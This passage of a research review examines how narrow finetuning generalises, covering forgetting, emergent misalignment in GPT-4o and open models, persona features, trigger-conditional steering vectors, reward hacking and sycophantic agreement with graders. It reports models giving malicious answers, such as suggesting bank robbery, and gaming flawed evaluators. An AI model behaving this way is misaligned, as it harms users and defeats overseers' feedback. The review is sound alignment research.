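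Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Continued pretraining on code or maths, the closest case to domain finetuning, caused losses across all subjects and brought few gains outside the new field. Instruction tuning clearly improved maths performance, but it caused the greatest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

Some of these losses were changes in answer format. When asked who had been president of the United States, a model specialised in code might add program code to its reply or put the answer inside code. Showing it a few examples of the right format reduced the problem. Other models answered with a number when the test required a letter. The simple-feature account explains these cases well, since the model has picked up a new style without losing the answer. It does not explain why culture and general knowledge suffered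 most in instruction tuning, because a new style should affect answers on all subjects. Those losses may involve facts that pretraining had stored only weakly. Ghosal and colleagues found that finetuning can suppress such facts.

Harmon and colleagues also tried to recover lost answers by averaging a model's weights with those of the original, but this did not work reliably. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, mixing in even a small share of the original weights worsened performance, possibly because training had moved the weights too far from the originals.

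## Narrow training data and broad changes in behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for Python code with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data fit two rules equally well, one to write insecure code and the other to behave badly in general. The model may have learned the general rule because it is simpler.

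Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside programming. For each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Finetuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned on 44 test questions, but finetuning it on the correct answers did not. After finetuning on wrong car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

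How often this happens varies widely. Turner and colleagues (2025) report that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models.

Reinforcement learning can also cause general misalignment. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned. Because rewards contain so little information, the researchers suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

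### The narrow solution and the general one

A model finetuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. The general rule is simpler because it doesn't depend on the topic, and it fits the training data just as well. But a pretrained model can already tell medical questions from others, so learning to limit the bad advice to medicine might take very little extra training.

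Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, therefore compared a narrow solution with a general one on efficiency (the loss each reaches for a given size of weight change), stability when the weights are perturbed, and influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. They argue that the general solution is easier to learn.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. A rank-1 adapter takes the dot product of the activations with a vector b, then adds that multiple of a fixed output direction. Suppose adding this direction makes the model give bad advice, and fitting the training data requires a multiple of 1 on medical prompts. Suppose also that the activations for all prompts share a component of length 3, and that medical prompts have an extra component of length 1 at right angles to it.

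| | Smallest b that fits the data | Smallest b that ignores other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length of b | 0.32 | 1 |
| Multiple on medical prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple on other prompts | 0.9 | 0 |
| Largest error on medical prompts if noise changes b by a tenth of its length | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The general solution needs a weight change only a third as large, and proportional noise disturbs it a third as much. Both advantages have the same cause, so efficiency and stability are not independent evidence in this example. The two adapters have the same number of parameters, so counting parameters would not reveal the difference.

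Efficiency and stability are the measures closest to simplicity. A solution is more efficient if it needs a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if more of the nearby parameter settings also work, as in the volume argument for simple functions. But both depend on the pretrained model. For example, if medical prompts had an extra component of length 3 instead of 1, the narrow solution would need a weight change only 1.4 times as large as the general one.

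How much a direction changes the model's predictions on pretraining text is closer to a measure of familiarity, since a direction with a large effect is probably one the model already uses. But a general solution is active on all kinds of text, while a narrow one is active mostly on medical text, so the general one could have a larger effect even if the behaviour were unfamiliar to the model. A fairer test would compare general bad advice with another unconditional change of the same size.

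Attempts to find a better narrow solution by changing the training schedule have had mixed results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none gave better behaviour elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, however, models mastered the training task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. These results are compatible because the loss can keep falling after a model has mostly mastered the task.

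The early-stopping result is some evidence against the idea that models learn the general solution sooner. But a single growing change could produce the same delay if it had to be stronger to affect answers to unrelated questions than to affect the training task. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Similarly, Zhang and Wu found that higher learning rates shifted topic and style more but hardly changed the learning of facts.

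### Finetuning as a nearly constant change

The general solution would be especially simple if a model could implement it by adding the same vector to its activations on every input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that finetuning often does roughly this in cases where a model draws conclusions that are not stated in its finetuning data. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to pick the risky option in many scenarios, without being told which option was risky, and could then describe itself as a risk-taker. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and could then name the city.

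They trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along one line, although the adapter could have used 64 directions. Training a single vector instead of an adapter worked as well or better on these tasks. For a model finetuned to be cautious, the words most closely aligned with the adapter's vector included "lowering" and "cautious", along with words for "reduce" in several other languages.

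Adding the same vector to every prompt can still produce behaviour that varies with the prompt. In a further task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. A single vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. If so, a narrow solution might sometimes be as simple as a general one, because the model's existing attention can make the behaviour depend on the trigger.

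*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the constant-vector analysis to models finetuned on insecure code. Constant vectors can also improve abilities. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training these vectors with reinforcement learning improved maths scores nearly as much as full finetuning in most cases, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gap. The paper's working assumption is that such a vector can only amplify features the model already has.

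The traces that Minder and colleagues found are constant changes of this kind. The researchers measured them on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, then converted them into words and sample texts. They tested 33 finetuned models, six of which had emergent misalignment. An AI agent that could see the words and texts and ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of finetuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

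Most of these models had been finetuned with LoRA, so the low rank might have caused the traces. To check, Minder and colleagues repeated the finetuning on three false facts in three models, using both LoRA and full finetuning. Full finetuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA, so the constant change does not come only from LoRA's limited capacity.

The uniformity of the data seems to matter more. Ordinary chat finetuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace, and more realistic finetuning on biomedical, food or satellite images left a weak one. A constant change may therefore be common in experiments on narrow data but much less important in the finetuning that produces most assistants.

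### Personas, erosion and distance

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to what the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features, and trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They picked out the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the strongest feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting that direction from the finetuned models made them less misaligned.

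On this account, pretraining teaches a model many personas, and finetuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it. This explanation relies on what the model has already learned, but it is compatible with a preference for simple solutions. A model that already represents a malicious character needs only a small change to behave like one, just as a network that already computes x₁x₂ can compute parity with a linear rule.

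In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any narrow finetuning. Persona directions from four unrelated domains shared a small common core, 82% of which lay outside a comparable core for style. The shift is therefore mostly distinct from the change in style that Zhang and Wu measured. The intervention that prevented misalignment also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the finetuning was meant to teach, which may mean that the model had no easy way to learn that behaviour alone. The evidence comes from one model that was already instruction-tuned, so it can't show that pretraining created the structure.

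*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow finetuning erodes the alignment a model already has. If the loss of safety training were the cause, models without that training should change less. But after finetuning on wrong answers, a version of GPT-4o with no safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This is evidence against the loss of safety training as the cause, although the model could still have lost other habits it learned as an assistant.

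Quick recovery also seems to be evidence against erosion. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduced misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with correct health advice. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that near-instant recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, repeated finetuning could switch the models between misaligned and aligned several times. Response length is a very simple feature, and researchers who don't control for it can easily mistake it for a change in character.

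In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After finetuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing only the data's format, between advice and code, lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found no misalignment direction common to all datasets. Removing the direction found with insecure code from one model finetuned on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

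The correlation is probably higher than it would be for individual prompts, because they averaged the prompts in groups and reported the best layer. Their evidence against personas is also uneven. For models that they only prompted to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged close to zero but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. For Olmo 3.1, prompting and finetuning gave nearly the same correlation.

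The general solution could be easier even if the effect weakens with distance from the training data. In the rank-1 example, the smallest adapter affects all prompts, but it has the largest effect on those that resemble the training data. The lack of a common direction is harder to reconcile with a single persona, though different datasets could strengthen different personas.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) provides some evidence for a common cause within a dataset. A behaviour's frequency in one domain predicts its frequency in another almost linearly, once both are converted to positions on a bell curve. If the line had a slope of 1 and 50% bad medical advice went with 16% bad DIY advice, then 84% bad medical advice would go with 50% bad DIY advice. One would expect this pattern if finetuning shifted a single underlying quantity and each domain had its own threshold for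 the behaviour.

### Separating simplicity from familiarity

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of familiarity. The model was trained on behaviours such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) under a prompt that gave it a particular character. In some runs, it had first learned to respond to ordinary web text under that prompt as it would under its default prompt. In all nine conditions, this earlier training made the behaviours spread more widely. With a character called Competitor, a measure of how far reward hacking stayed confined to the training prompt fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

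The training data for the behaviour was the same in both cases, so the complexity of the target rule as stated in words cannot explain the difference. The cases differed in how close the training context was to the model's usual persona. This fits the result in *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, where adding simple system prompts during training reduced the spread. The model can tie what it learns to a cue that is absent later, as with the sentence that Zhang, Li and Wu added before medical textbooks.

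Neither experiment varies simplicity while holding familiarity constant. One could do this by finetuning a model on medical questions answered with an arbitrary habit that no character in its pretraining text is likely to have, such as choosing words according to an invented rule. As with bad advice, the general rule ("always do this") is shorter than the narrow one ("do this in medical answers"). The habit should spread to other subjects about as widely as bad advice does if the lack of a condition explains the spread, but much less widely if familiar personas do. Repeating the efficiency comparison at successive pretraining checkpoints would also help, because an advantage due to personas should grow as the model learns them.

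### Intended behaviour and supervisors' errors

The same preference for easy solutions could help developers. Human raters and automated graders make mistakes, but a model might learn what they intended instead of copying the mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that if the feedback is nearly right, the intended behaviour may be the simplest rule that fits it.

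Their main evidence is weak-to-strong generalisation. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models corrected some of the errors without seeing the true answers. The strong models recovered more of the true answers if they first had unsupervised training related to the task. That training should make the relevant concept easier to use, which again suggests that a model learns the intended rule rather than another when it already knows the concept and the rule is therefore simple for it.

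The argument works best for random errors. Suppose 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong. If the errors are random, recording them takes about 0.29 bits per label, and no short rule can reduce that. But if the errors all occur when a user has confidently stated a wrong answer, a rule such as "agree with confident users" predicts them. If adding this rule takes 100 bits, it saves more bits than it uses after about 350 labels. More data can then favour the worse rule, as in Marty and colleagues' experiments.

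A shortcut could also be simpler than the intended behaviour from the start. For example, agreeing with everyone requires no knowledge of the right answer. It is harder to tell which behaviour is simpler in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has learned when people can't check its answers. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. When the judge is wrong, the simulator fits the feedback better. It is also simpler if the model can predict human judgements more easily than it can report its own knowledge.

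To remove systematic errors, Harris and colleagues use descriptions of the evaluator rather than relying on simplicity. They add one to each training prompt, then describe a better evaluator when the model is in use. In one experiment, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with about 50% when the labels were missing or shuffled. The original model scored 82.0% before this finetuning, so the labels recovered only part of the lost even-handedness.

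In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for rejecting a wrong answer was always 1. If the variable reward averaged 1, always agreeing would have earned as much reward overall as judging accurately, and it is the simpler policy. Trained without labels, the model wrongly agreed in 47.9% of cases, about as often as before training. Trained with labels stating how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and tested with a description of a strict evaluator, it wrongly agreed in 21.6%. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its original habit of agreeing.

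The model had already seen labels under which accuracy earned more reward than agreement, so the strict evaluator differed only modestly from its training. Developers rarely know their evaluators' errors well enough to write such labels, and a model's preference for the intended rule would matter most for the errors they have not noticed.
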